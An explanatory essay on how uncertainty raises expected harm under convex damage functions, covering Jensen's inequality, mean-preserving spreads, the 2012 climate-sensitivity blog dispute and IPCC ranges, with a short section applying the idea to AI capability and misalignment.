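# When uncertainty raises expected harm: convex damages and mean-preserving spreads, from climate change to AI

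## The argument that uncertainty raises expected harm

According to an argument from economics and climate research, uncertainty about how bad a threat will be is a reason to act sooner, though some people treat it as a reason to wait. If harm rises at an increasing rate as the threat grows, a wide range of possible threat sizes brings more expected harm than a narrow range with the same average. This is because a threat that turns out larger than average adds more harm than one smaller by the same amount avoids. The argument rests on Jensen's inequality. Climate researchers have long applied it to uncertainty about future warming, but its application to artificial intelligence is newer and far less developed.

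### The dispute of 2012

The argument reached a wider public through a dispute between bloggers. In November 2011 David Murray, then chairman of Australia's Future Fund, which invests public money to cover government pensions, said in a television interview about climate change that without certainty that the problem exists, "we shouldn't take actions which have a high severity the other way". The Conversation's *Uncertainty isn't cause for climate complacency* later cited the remark as typical of a common view. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, responded with three blog posts in 2012. The first, *Uncertainty is not your Friend*, parodied Murray's attitude as "there is so much uncertainty that I am certain there isn't a problem."

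The reply began with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The best estimate at the time was about 3°C, with a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. Lewandowsky simulated four sets of possible values that all averaged about 3°C and differed only in their spread. The share of values above 5°C, a level he called catastrophic, was 0.07% in the narrowest set and 14% in the widest.

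The widest set also contained more mild outcomes, with 42% of its values below 2°C. The second post, *The Inescapable Implication of Uncertainty*, explains why these do not offset the high temperatures. Lewandowsky converted each simulated temperature into damage using an upward-curving function, then averaged the results. The average damage was about 50% higher for the wide set than for the tight one, although the average warming was the same, because the high temperatures added much more damage than the low ones avoided.

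Ben Pile, a blogger critical of environmentalism, replied that Lewandowsky had reinvented the precautionary principle, the rule that people should act against a possible harm even before they know how large it is. In June 2012 the climate scientist Judith Curry posted long extracts from both men on her blog, Climate Etc., and asked her readers who had the stronger arguments. A few days later another climate scientist, James Annan, called Lewandowsky's point elementary in *The costs of uncertainty* (Annan 2012) and gave the arithmetic to show it.

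### Averages and curves

That arithmetic uses a few terms that need defining. A distribution lists the values an uncertain quantity might take and the probability of each. For one throw of a fair die, it contains the numbers one to six, each with a probability of one in six. The expected value is the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities. For the die it is 3.5, which is not a possible result of any throw. Much of the quarrel of 2012 came from reading "expected" in its everyday sense instead of this technical one.

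A harm function gives the harm for each value of an uncertain quantity. Climate economists call theirs a damage function, and it gives the loss from a rise in temperature, usually as a percentage of GDP. Expected harm is the average of the possible harms, each weighted by its probability. It can differ from the harm at the average value. Suppose a player rolls a fair die and must pay the square of the result in dollars. The average roll is 3.5, and its square is 12.25. But the six possible payments are 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 dollars, which average about 15.17, so the expected payment is almost three dollars more than the payment at the average roll.

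The two numbers part company because squaring is a convex function. A convex function curves upward, like a cup: each further step of the quantity adds at least as much harm as the step before. A concave function curves the other way, like a cap, and each further step adds no more than the step before. A straight line just meets both definitions. (The words are easy to swap. Annan's post first said "concave" where it meant "convex", until a reader pointed out the slip.)

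On a graph of damage against warming, convex damages appear as a curve that steepens as warming increases. A straight line joining the points on the curve at 2°C and 4°C has its midpoint directly above 3°C. The height of that midpoint is the average of the two damages, which is the expected harm if both outcomes are equally likely. The curve passes below the midpoint, and the vertical gap between them is the uncertainty premium, the expected harm under uncertainty minus the harm at the average warming. If the two points move out to 1°C and 5°C, the gap widens.

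Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, extends the drawing from two points to any distribution that has an average. For a convex function, the average of the function is at least the function of the average. With *X* for the uncertain quantity, *f* for the harm function and E for "the expected value of", it reads:

E[*f*(*X*)] ≥ *f*(E[*X*])

Jensen's inequality reverses for a concave function. It compares uncertainty only with certainty, so comparing more uncertainty with less requires another theorem and a precise definition of "more uncertain".

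### Annan's example

Annan took his damage function from DICE, a model of the climate and the economy by the economist William Nordhaus. Damage, in percent of GDP, equals 0.284 times the square of the warming in degrees. He assumed that carbon dioxide doubles and then stays constant, so the eventual warming equals the climate sensitivity.

If everyone knows the sensitivity is 3°C, the loss is 2.6% of GDP. Now suppose it is either 2°C or 4°C, with even odds. The loss will be either 1.1% or 4.5%, so the average sensitivity is still 3°C but the expected loss rises to 2.8%. Even odds of 1°C or 5°C raise it to 3.7%, and even odds of 0°C or 6°C raise it to 5.1%.

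The premium follows a pattern that Annan did not spell out. If warming is equally likely to be *t* degrees above or below 3°C, the average of the squared warming is 9 + *t*², so the premium is 0.284 times *t*². Doubling *t* therefore quadruples the premium. In the widest case, where *t* is 3, the premium equals the damage from a certain 3°C, so uncertainty doubles the expected loss.

All of this comes from the curvature of the damage function, as two alternative functions show. One is a straight line, 0.852 times the warming, and the other is concave, 1.476 times the square root of the warming. Like Annan's function, both give damages of 2.6% if warming is certain to be 3°C.

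| Warming, with even odds | Convex (Annan's square) | Straight line | Concave (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3°C for certain | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2°C or 4°C | 2.8% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1°C or 5°C | 3.7% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 0°C or 6°C | 5.1% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

On the straight line, a degree less warming reduces the loss by exactly as much as a degree more increases it, so the premium is zero however uncertain the warming is. On the square-root curve, each extra degree adds less damage than the one before. A degree less warming therefore reduces the loss by more than a degree more increases it, and the premium is negative. At the widest spread of possible warming, uncertainty lowers the expected loss by about 0.7% of GDP.

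The premium does not depend on whether warming does harm overall. One of Annan's commenters proposed the damage function 0.284 × *T* × (*T* − 10), where *T* is the warming in °C. This function is also convex, but its best outcome is 5°C of warming, which brings a gain of 7.1% of GDP. Annan accepted the example and replied that uncertainty would still make matters worse. He was right, since with even odds of 4°C or 6°C the expected gain falls to 6.8%. The premium is 0.3% of GDP, the same as for one degree either side on Annan's own function, because the two functions have the same curvature. Somebody who thinks moderate warming is good for the economy can therefore accept the whole argument and still see no cause for alarm.

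### What the objections reach

The concave column refutes the claim that the argument is just the precautionary principle. That principle calls for action wherever serious harm is possible, whatever the shape of the harm function. The result of an expected-harm calculation depends on that shape, and a concave function favours the person who finds doubt reassuring. Lewandowsky's blog posts said too little about how much the argument depends on the function being convex, but *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* (Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues, 2014) states this condition in its abstract and treats the precautionary principle as a separate approach.

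Pile had another objection, which Curry quoted at length. He wrote that a gambler's doubt about a throw does not affect how the die lands, and so "uncertainty has no relation to actual risk". He was right about the die, but expected harm is used for planning, and how much a planner should set aside depends on what the planner knows. With the same die, the player who pays the square of the throw in dollars needs to set aside about $15.17 a game before the throws, but the exact sum owed after them.

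Geoff Chambers, who defended Pile in the comments on Annan's post, made the objection better. He argued that the climate has one true sensitivity and that the distribution describes only people's estimates of it. Annan agreed that the argument needs a Bayesian reading of probability, in which a probability measures how strongly someone should believe something given the evidence. A critic may reject that reading and allow probabilities only for repeatable events such as throws of a die, but such a critic cannot then give any expected damage, low or high, for a one-off warming of the planet.

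Lewandowsky's wording caused some of the trouble. In the passage that Pile attacked, he had written that expected damages "will necessarily be greater than anticipated", which sounds like a forecast. He had also written that things were more likely to turn out worse than expected than to turn out better. If "expected" means the average, that claim is false in his own simulations, because they used a lopsided distribution with a long upper tail, in which more than half of the values lie below the average. A commenter on Annan's post saw that the claim holds only if "expected" means the single most likely value. The theorem doesn't require a lopsided distribution, as Annan's example with even odds shows, and it doesn't establish which outcome is likely.

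Tom Fiddaman, another commenter, thought Pile was arguing that the average was too high, not that there was doubt around it. Pile's list of past alarms he considered overblown, including the Y2K computer bug and several flu pandemics, fits that reading. Jensen's inequality does not refute this objection. Suppose people were certain of 3°C of warming, and new doubts change that to even odds of 1°C or 4°C. The average falls to 2.5°C, and the expected loss on Annan's curve falls from 2.6% to 2.4%, even though uncertainty has increased.

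Annan challenged his critics to find a plausible damage function and a reasonable distribution for which more uncertainty around an unchanged average would not raise expected harm. He added that any plausible function would be convex. If he is right about that, nobody can meet the challenge, and a critic can only dispute that damage is convex or that the average stays the same.

### The same dispute about AI

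People now argue about artificial intelligence in similar terms. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology, just as nobody could foresee those of the printing press, and that society should go ahead with AI. Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* accused him of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine, which is almost the same argument as the one in Lewandowsky's parody of Murray.

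The rebuttal from Astral Codex Ten instead argued that ignorance does not justify putting the chance of disaster near zero, and estimated the chance of human extinction at 33%. This is a dispute about how probable the disaster is, much like the one Fiddaman detected behind Pile's objections, and it does not show that uncertainty by itself raises expected harm.

Whether uncertainty raises the expected harm from AI matters to policymakers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. By Jensen's inequality, gaps in the evidence add to the expected harm from waiting if the damage function for AI is convex, and subtract from it if the function is concave.

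Applying the inequality to AI requires an uncertain quantity in place of temperature. Two candidates are capability and misalignment. Capability is how much an AI system can do, on some stated scale. Misalignment is how far a system's aims or behaviour depart from what its developers or users intend. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment slightly differently, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. Under either definition, misalignment varies by degree, as the input to a harm function must.

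Nobody knows how capable or how misaligned AI systems will be in the next few years. Uncertainty about either raises expected harm only if harm is convex, meaning that each equal increase in capability or misalignment adds at least as much harm as the one before, and some add more. Economists have at least tried to measure how damage grows with each degree of warming. Whether harm from AI is convex is an open question.

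## What a mean-preserving spread is and when it raises expected harm

Jensen's inequality alone cannot show whether a wide range of possible values brings more expected harm than a narrow range. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, answered this question for gambles over money. They listed four plausible definitions of what it means for one uncertain quantity to be more variable than another, and proved that three of them are equivalent.

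Let *X* and *Y* be two descriptions of one uncertain quantity, such as the eventual warming, with *Y* the more uncertain. The three equivalent statements are:

- *Y* has the same distribution as *X* plus noise, where the noise averages zero at every value of *X*.
- The distribution of *Y* comes from that of *X* by moving probability outward from the middle, in one step or many, with the mean fixed.
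- Every convex harm function has an expected value at least as high under *Y* as under *X*.

A change from *X* to *Y* that meets these conditions is a mean-preserving spread. Rothschild and Stiglitz stated the condition on harm in terms of preferences, requiring that everyone who is risk-averse, meaning they have a concave utility function, prefers *X* to *Y*. The negative of a concave utility function is a convex harm function, so this is the same condition. The remaining answer on their list, that *Y* has a higher variance, is a weaker condition.

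The noise must average zero at every value of *X* because noise that averages zero only overall can reduce uncertainty. Suppose warming will be 2°C or 4°C with even odds, and the noise is always +1°C in the 2°C case and −1°C in the 4°C case. This noise averages zero overall, but adding it gives 3°C for certain. The theorem excludes it because it does not average zero in either case. Rothschild and Stiglitz at first asked only for noise uncorrelated with *X*, until the economist Arthur Goldberger pointed out that their condition is stronger than that.

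### A small case

The starting point, *X*, is again warming of 2°C or 4°C with equal probability. Suppose new doubts leave the 2°C case unchanged but split the 4°C case into 3°C or 5°C, equally likely. The new distribution, *Y*, is 2°C with probability 1/2, and 3°C or 5°C with probability 1/4 each, so the mean is still 3°C.

This change moves probability from 4°C to 3°C and 5°C. The same change can be described as adding noise that is zero when *X* is 2°C and plus or minus one degree when *X* is 4°C. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, credit the economist David Hirshleifer with noticing how close the two ideas are. Moving probability away from a point is like waiting for the original outcome and adding a new gamble if the outcome is that point.

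Annan's damage function sets damage, as a percentage of GDP, at 0.284 times the square of the warming in °C. Damage is 4.54% at 4°C, while the damages at 3°C and 5°C average 4.83%. The 4°C case has a probability of one half, so replacing it with equal chances of 3°C and 5°C raises expected damage by half the difference, from 2.84% to 2.98%.

For any convex harm function, adding noise that averages zero at each value of *X* either raises expected harm or leaves it unchanged. At each value of *X*, the noise replaces a certain outcome with a gamble that has the same average, so by Jensen's inequality expected harm at that value can't fall. Averaging over the values of *X* preserves the inequality, so overall expected harm can't fall either.

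### The exact change in expected harm

To get an exact formula, start with the simplest convex functions that are not straight lines. Each is zero up to some value *t* and then rises in a straight line, so the harm at *x* is max(0, *x* − *t*). Insurers know these kinked functions well. The expected value of one is the fair price of a contract that pays whatever part of a loss exceeds *t*, as Guéant (2026), in *Convex Order Beyond Dimension One*, explains. Let *S*(*t*) be the increase in that price when *Y* replaces *X*:

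*S*(*t*) = E[max(0, *Y* − *t*)] − E[max(0, *X* − *t*)]

There is another way to calculate *S*(*t*). Let *F*(*u*) be the probability that *X* is at most *u*, and *G*(*u*) the same for *Y*. These are the cumulative distributions. If *X* and *Y* have the same mean, *S*(*t*) is the gap between them, accumulated from the lowest possible value up to *t*:

*S*(*t*) = ∫ [*G*(*u*) − *F*(*u*)] d*u*, for *u* up to *t*

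In the small case, *G* exceeds *F* by 1/4 between 3°C and 4°C, falls short of it by 1/4 between 4°C and 5°C, and equals it elsewhere. The accumulated gap, *S*(*t*), therefore rises from zero at 3°C to 1/4 at 4°C and returns to zero at 5°C. For every mean-preserving spread, *S*(*t*) is never negative and ends at zero. Rothschild and Stiglitz call these the integral conditions.

Now write *D* for the harm function, in place of the *f* used for Jensen's inequality. Its slope *D*′(*t*) is the marginal harm, the extra harm from one more unit, and its curvature *D*″(*t*) is the rate at which marginal harm grows. Imagine following the graph of *D* from the lowest possible value, *a*. If the slope never changed, the graph would be a straight line. Each increase in slope near a value *t* bends the graph upward from there on, which has the same effect as adding a small kinked function. Adding up all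 the bends gives

*D*(*x*) = *D*(*a*) + *D*′(*a*)(*x* − *a*) + ∫ *D*″(*t*) max(0, *x* − *t*) d*t*

Take the expected value of both sides under *Y*, do the same under *X*, and subtract. The straight-line part cancels because the means are equal, and each kinked function leaves its *S*(*t*). The change in expected harm is therefore

E[*D*(*Y*)] − E[*D*(*X*)] = ∫ *D*″(*t*) *S*(*t*) d*t*

In the small case, Annan's function has a constant curvature of 0.568, and the graph of *S* is a triangle with base 2 and height 1/4, so its area is 1/4. The product of the curvature and the area is 0.142% of GDP, which matches the rise from 2.84% to 2.98%.

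The formula also shows why the condition on convex functions is equivalent to the condition on *S*. Kinked functions are convex, so if every convex function has at least as high an expected value under *Y*, then *S*(*t*) cannot be negative anywhere. Conversely, if neither *S* nor the curvature is ever negative, the integral cannot be negative either. It is therefore enough to test the kinked functions. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, call this the basis approach and argue that it underlies all the standard results of this type. The same idea appears in finance, where the payoff of a call option is a kinked function of the share price. *On certain representations of pricing functionals* (2021) proves that the prices of call options determine the price of any contract with a convex payoff.

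If *X* is constant, the integral equals the uncertainty premium. *Refinements of Jensen's Inequality for Twice-Differentiable Convex Functions with Bounded Hessian* (Mishra, 2026) gives the formula for this case, where *S*(*t*) = ½(E|*Y* − *t*| − |*μ* − *t*|) and *μ* is the mean.

### The history of the theorem

According to Rasmusen (2019), in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*, economists published four overlapping papers in leading journals in 1969 and 1970, and all seem to have realised at once that variance is a bad measure of risk. Mathematicians had already proved much of the theorem. The usual reference is the 1934 book *Inequalities* by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and Volker Strassen proved the equivalence between the noise and convex-function conditions in 1965. Rothschild and Stiglitz acknowledged in 1972 that parts of their result were not new.

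Their proof also contained a mistake. They defined a single spread as moving probability from two separate points in the middle to two points further out. If warming is certain to be 3°C, there is only one point to take probability from, so Annan's step from 3°C to even odds of 2°C or 4°C does not fit that definition. Around 1990 Rasmusen, who was teaching the paper at UCLA, found a strict inequality in the proof where a weak one belonged. He and Petrakis proposed the simpler spread used in the small case above, which moves probability from one point to a point on either side. Rothschild wrote back that "there is a glitch in our proof", but the journal declined to print a correction.

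In 2011, Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed with a counterexample that the two definitions of a single spread are not interchangeable, contrary to what Rasmusen and Petrakis had believed. The equivalence still holds after all these corrections, which Abe (2024) reviews in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*. For distributions with finitely many values, Abe also proves directly that if *S* is never negative and the means are equal, a finite series of three-point movements leads from *X* to *Y*, using only values that *X* or *Y* already had. Machina and Pratt (1997), in *Increasing Risk*, built such a series, and the noise as well, from a more general definition of a spread.

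The 1970 proof covered only quantities with a bounded range. Guéant states the theorem for any distributions with a finite mean. *Martingale representations without finite or well-defined mean* (Côté, Hu and Wang, 2026) extends the equivalence between noise and convex functions to distributions whose tails are so heavy that the mean is infinite or undefined. The ranking is of little use to a planner in such cases. Any convex harm function that is not constant has an infinite or undefined expected value under a distribution without a mean, so that distribution counts as at least as uncertain as every other.

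### One spread or every spread

A particular mean-preserving spread can raise expected harm even if the harm function is not convex. The function must be convex, though, to guarantee that no such spread lowers expected harm. Wherever its graph bends downward, spreading a value in the middle of the bend to two nearby values with the same mean lowers expected harm.

Suppose the harm from warming, in some unit, is 0 at 3°C, 1 at 4°C, 4 at 5°C and 5 at 6°C. Harm rises by 1, then 3, then 1, so the curve steepens and then flattens, and is neither convex nor concave. If the warming is certain to be 4°C, the harm is 1. Spreading that value to even odds of 3°C or 5°C doubles expected harm to 2. Spreading the 5°C outcome to even odds of 4°C or 6°C then lowers expected harm to 1.5. The warming is now 3°C with probability 1/2, and 4°C or 6°C with probability 1/4 each.

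Both steps are mean-preserving spreads, yet expected harm rises in the first and falls in the second. It still rises overall, from 1 to 1.5, even though part of the curve is concave. Rothschild and Stiglitz observed that every differentiable function that is neither convex nor concave allows such a reversal.

The integral shows that a given spread raises expected harm if and only if the average curvature of the harm function is positive, with *S*(*t*) as the weight on each value *t*. Curvature has no effect where *S* is zero. In the small case, *S* is zero below 3°C and above 5°C, so damages could level off after 5°C without changing the result. If harm rises steeply around a threshold and then flattens, the result depends on which side of the threshold carries more of the weight.

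An argument about a particular change in uncertainty therefore requires evidence of where the probability moved and how harm curves there. If nothing is known about where it moved, the argument requires harm to be convex over the whole range of possible values.

### Half the curvature times the variance

The formula can also be written in terms of variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When *D*(*x*) = *x*², the curvature is 2 everywhere, so the expected square changes by twice the area under *S*. Because the mean stays the same, the variance rises by the same amount, and the area under *S* is therefore half the rise in variance. In general, then, the change in expected harm equals the weighted average curvature times half the rise in variance.

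This is exact, but it requires the whole of *S*. A common approximation replaces the weighted average with the curvature at the mean. If the starting point is certainty, it gives

uncertainty premium ≈ ½ × *D*″(*μ*) × variance

For Annan's function the approximation gives the exact premium, because a quadratic function has the same curvature everywhere.

For other functions, the error depends on how fast the curvature changes and how far the outcomes lie from the mean. Mishra gives an upper bound of one sixth of the largest rate at which the curvature changes, times the average cubed distance from the mean. This bound is useful when the distribution is narrow and the curvature changes slowly. It is infinite when the curvature can change arbitrarily fast, as it does for an exponential function on an unbounded range.

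Liao and Berg (2017), in *Sharpening Jensen's Inequality*, give an example where the approximation is poor. The uncertain quantity has an exponential distribution with mean 1, so small values are the most likely but there is a long upper tail. The harm function is *e* to the power *x*/2. The true premium is about 0.351, but half the curvature at the mean times the variance gives only 0.206, because the curve bends much more sharply in the tail than at the mean. Liao and Berg's method puts the premium above 0.176 but cannot give a finite upper limit. If the harm function is instead *e* to the power *x*, the approximation gives a premium of 1.36, but the true expected harm is infinite.

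Much of the approximation's error comes from skewness, meaning a longer tail on one side than the other. If the long tail is on the upper side and the curvature grows with *x*, the approximation tends to be too low. Mishra adds terms for skewness and for the weight of the tails, which help when the higher derivatives of the harm function don't get too large.

The approximation can also miss the premium entirely. A kinked function has no curvature except at the kink. If the mean lies below the kink, the approximation gives zero, even if some possible values lie above the kink and do harm.

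### Why higher variance is not enough

A mean-preserving spread always raises the variance, unless nothing moved, because squared distance from the mean is a convex function. But a distribution can have the same mean as another and a higher variance without being a mean-preserving spread of it. Let *X* be 0 with probability 0.98, and 5 or −5 with probability 0.01 each. Let *Y* be 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both have a mean of zero, and the variance is 0.5 for *X* and 1 for *Y*, but *Y* is not a mean-preserving spread of *X*.

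Now let harm be zero up to 4 and rise by one unit for each unit above that, so that *D*(*x*) = max(0, *x* − 4). Every possible value of *Y* is below 4, so its expected harm is zero. Under *X*, the value 5 has a probability of 0.01 and does one unit of harm, so expected harm is 0.01. Although the harm function is convex and the means are equal, *Y* has the higher variance and the lower expected harm.

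The reason is that *S* becomes negative. At *t* = 0 it is 0.45, because *Y* has much more probability a moderate distance from zero. At *t* = 4 it is −0.01, because only *X* has any probability that far out. A harm function that curves mostly near zero makes *Y* look worse, and one that curves mostly far from zero makes *X* look worse. Smooth functions disagree in the same way:

| Harm function | Expected harm under *X* | Expected harm under *Y* |
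|---|---|---|
| *x*² | 0.5 | 1 |
| *x*⁴ | 12.5 | 1 |
| max(0, *x* − 4) | 0.01 | 0 |

Neither distribution is a mean-preserving spread of the other, so neither is more uncertain in the sense of Rothschild and Stiglitz. They call their ranking partial because it leaves many pairs of distributions unranked. Variance ranks every pair with the same mean, but Rothschild and Stiglitz found that this ranking reliably agrees with expected utility only when utility is quadratic. By the same reasoning, it reliably predicts which distribution has higher expected harm only when harm is quadratic.

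Comparing variances is enough to identify a mean-preserving spread if the distributions have the same mean and shape. If *Y* is *X* stretched about its mean, like Annan's pairs of temperatures as they move apart, *Y* is a mean-preserving spread of *X*. The economist James Tobin had defended using variance for such changes. Normal distributions (bell curves) all have the same shape, and Guéant confirms that comparing variances is enough for two of them with the same mean. Climate sensitivity and many other uncertain quantities have lopsided distributions, and for them a larger variance may come with a change of shape.

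### Holding the mean, the median or the mode fixed

A wider distribution of the same general type may not be a mean-preserving spread, because its mean may have moved. The median is the value with half the probability on either side, and the mode is the most likely value. In a symmetric distribution with one peak, both equal the mean, so "the same central estimate" has only one meaning. In a lopsided distribution the three differ, and widening the distribution while holding one fixed moves the others.

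A lognormal distribution shows how much this matters. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm has a normal distribution, so it is always positive and has a long upper tail. If the logarithm has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the median of the quantity is *e* to the power *m*. The mean is the median times *e* to the power *s*²/2, and the mode is the median divided by *e* to the power *s*². As *s* grows, the mean moves further above the median and the mode moves further below it.

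Suppose warming has a lognormal distribution and *s* doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The table shows what happens if the mean, the median or the mode stays at 3°C, using the three damage functions from the comparison of convex, straight and concave curves. Each entry gives the values before and after the doubling.

| Fixed at 3°C | Mean warming | Convex (Annan's square) | Straight line | Concave (square root) |
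|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 → 3.00°C | 2.72 → 3.28% | 2.56 → 2.56% | 2.54 → 2.48% |
| Median | 3.10 → 3.40°C | 2.90 → 4.21% | 2.64 → 2.90% | 2.58 → 2.64% |
| Mode | 3.29 → 4.36°C | 3.28 → 6.95% | 2.81 → 3.72% | 2.66 → 2.99% |

Expected damage rises only on the convex curve when the mean is fixed, but on all three when the median or the mode is fixed. On the straight line and the concave curve, the increase comes entirely from higher average warming.

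The higher mean also inflates the result on the convex curve. With the median fixed, expected damage rises by 1.32 percentage points, and more than two fifths of that increase is the extra damage at the higher mean. With the mode fixed, the share is nearly two thirds. In both cases, the rest of the increase comes from a larger uncertainty premium.

Widening a distribution around a fixed median can shift its mean, in a direction that depends on which tail is longer. If the lower tail is longer, the mean can fall, and expected harm may then fall even if the harm function is convex. The choice of scale also matters. If the logarithm of warming is normally distributed, widening that distribution around its mean keeps median warming fixed but raises mean warming.

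Suppose scientists report that the range of possible warming has widened but their best estimate is still 3°C. The theorem applies only if that estimate is a mean and the new distribution also passes the test on *S*. If the estimate is a median or a most likely value, measuring the harm from uncertainty itself requires first working out how far the mean has moved.

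## The climate argument and its premises

In a 2014 simulation, Lewandowsky and colleagues widened the distribution of climate sensitivity but kept its mean fixed, so the rise in expected damage cannot come from higher average warming.

### The 2014 simulation

Like Annan, they assumed that carbon dioxide doubles, in their case from about 275 to 550 parts per million. As in Lewandowsky's blog posts, they simulated four sets of possible sensitivities. Each set contained 10,000 values from a lognormal distribution with a mean of 3°C, and the standard deviations were 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.5°C. From the narrowest set to the widest, the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%, almost the same as in the blog posts, and the chance of one above 7°C rose from zero to 6.8%.

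Damage in the simulation equals the square of the warming, in arbitrary units. Average damage was 9.27 with the smallest standard deviation and 14.83 with the largest. The exact values are 9.25 and 15.25, because the expected square of any quantity is its mean squared plus its variance. The simulated 14.83 is too low because the draws happened to have a mean of 2.98°C and a standard deviation of 2.44°C, both slightly below the intended values.

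Uncertainty therefore raises expected damage by 65%, and nearly all of the increase comes from the upper tail. In the widest distribution, outcomes above 5°C have a 14% probability but account for 65% of the expected damage, compared with 0.2% in the narrowest distribution.

Lewandowsky and colleagues credited this result to Jensen's inequality and wrote that it holds whatever the shape of the distribution. But for it to hold for every convex damage function, the wider distribution must be a mean-preserving spread of the narrower one. Two lognormal distributions with the same mean always meet this condition.

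The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about emissions. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite Webster and colleagues, who estimated in 2003 that the standard deviation of warming by 2100 was 0.69°C from uncertainty about the climate alone, 0.76°C from uncertainty about emissions alone, and 1.18°C from both. If damages are proportional to the square of warming, the uncertainty premium is proportional to the variance, so both sources together produce nearly three times the premium of climate uncertainty alone.

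Applying the simulation to the real climate takes four premises:

- New uncertainty leaves mean warming unchanged.
- Damages are convex in warming.
- Discounting future damage does not reverse the result.
- Expected damage is the right thing to measure.

Lewandowsky and colleagues took the convexity of damages from economic models, all of which assume it. They quote a version of Nordhaus's damage function that falls slightly at first, reaches its minimum at 0.64°C and then rises ever faster. The world had already warmed by more than that. The models' agreement is weak evidence that damages are convex, because economists choose the form of the curve before they fit it. How sharply real damages curve has to be estimated from data.

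### Whether news leaves the mean alone

New evidence about the climate seldom widens the range of possible warming without also changing its average. In 2013, for example, a prominent study suggested that climate sensitivity over the coming decades might be lower than scientists had thought. Carbon Brief's *Reconciling the science, economics and policy of climate sensitivity* (2013) reports that some people took this as a reason to cut emissions more slowly, though the scientists who did the study replied that climate policies were too weak even for the lower estimate. The theorem doesn't apply to that dispute, which was about the centre of the range.

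Probability theory implies that evidence can narrow the range of climate sensitivity on average only if it can also move the mean. Suppose sensitivity is either 2°C or 4°C, with even odds, and a perfect study is about to reveal which. The mean is now 3°C, and the study will move it to 2°C or 4°C. More generally, for anyone who updates beliefs consistently, the average reduction in variance from new evidence equals the variance of the shifts it causes in the mean.

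Research on climate sensitivity cannot be expected to lower expected damage unless people act on what they learn. In the same example, with squared damages, expected damage is 10 before the study and either 4 or 16 after it, which still averages 10. This undermines the one optimistic conclusion that Lewandowsky and colleagues drew, that expected damage from unabated warming will fall if research reduces uncertainty about sensitivity.

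A mean-preserving spread is therefore a poor description of most news. It is more useful for correcting a common shortcut, in which a planner calculates the damage at average warming and ignores the rest of the distribution. If damages are convex, that planner underestimates expected damage, whether or not any news arrives.

### The IPCC's changing range

In 2007, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2°C to 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. In 2013 it widened the range by lowering the bottom to 1.5°C, and gave no best estimate. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser (2015) argued in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* that this change could be bad news even if the mean had fallen, although it made low sensitivity more plausible.

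They represented the 2007 assessment by five possible climate sensitivities with a mean of 3.12°C, and gave the middle one, 3°C, a probability of 66%. For 2013, they moved ten percentage points of that probability down to 0.9°C and 1.4°C, and the other 56 up to 3.25°C. The mean fell to 3.08°C, yet willingness to pay rose, meaning that society would give up a larger share of today's consumption to avoid the damage.

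In their example, they assumed that wellbeing is the logarithm of consumption, and that warming reduces this logarithm in proportion to the square of the warming. Willingness to pay therefore depends only on the expected square of the warming, which rose from 10.88 to 11.00 because the larger variance outweighed the lower mean.

The example answers the objection only in part, because it works only if the middle value rises. Freeman and colleagues calculated that willingness to pay increases only if the new middle value is above 3.2155°C. If it stays at 3°C, the mean falls to 2.94°C and the expected square to 10.13, so the news is good. The IPCC's 2013 summary did not mention a higher central value, although one chapter of the full report gave a mean of 3.2°C.

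As a check, the table uses a smooth distribution, a lognormal fitted to each of the IPCC's likely ranges, including the latest, so that 66% of the probability lies inside the range. Damages follow Annan's function.

| IPCC report | Likely range | Mean sensitivity | Damage at the mean | Uncertainty premium | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3.28°C | 3.06% | 0.61% | 3.67% |
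| 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3.07°C | 2.67% | 1.05% | 3.72% |
| 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3.26°C | 3.02% | 0.19% | 3.21% |

In the lognormal fit, the mean falls by about 0.2°C between 2007 and 2013 and expected damage rises slightly, as Freeman and colleagues argued. Damage rises in their example because the middle of the distribution moves up, but in the fit the middle moves down and damage rises because the upper tail gets fatter, with the chance of more than 6°C increasing from 5% to 7%. Whether the 2013 change was good or bad news depends on how the probabilities above 3°C changed, which the IPCC's ranges don't determine.

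The IPCC's 2021 assessment reversed the widening. Its chapter *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021) gave a best estimate of 3°C, a likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C and a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C. The mean of the fitted distribution rises, but expected damage falls by about half a percentage point because the premium shrinks by more than four fifths. This is the reverse of Freeman and colleagues' case, because the news is bad about the mean but good overall. The fall in expected damage depends on the upper tail being thin, and Forster and colleagues had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit.

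Research since then has mostly concerned the centre of the range. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, combined temperature fluctuations with simulated responses to carbon dioxide and got an estimate centred on 3.00°C. In 2026, Gyuleva, Fischer, Knutti and Sippel used satellite measurements of the Earth's energy imbalance and got a more worrying result. Connor (2026) explains in *Just when you thought it couldn’t get worse* that they found natural variability had been holding down surface warming, which made earlier estimates of sensitivity too low. Thierry (2026) summarises their finding as about 25% more warming than current projections.

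If every possible level of warming were 25% higher, damages proportional to the square of warming would rise by 56%, with or without uncertainty. That is far more than any change in the table.

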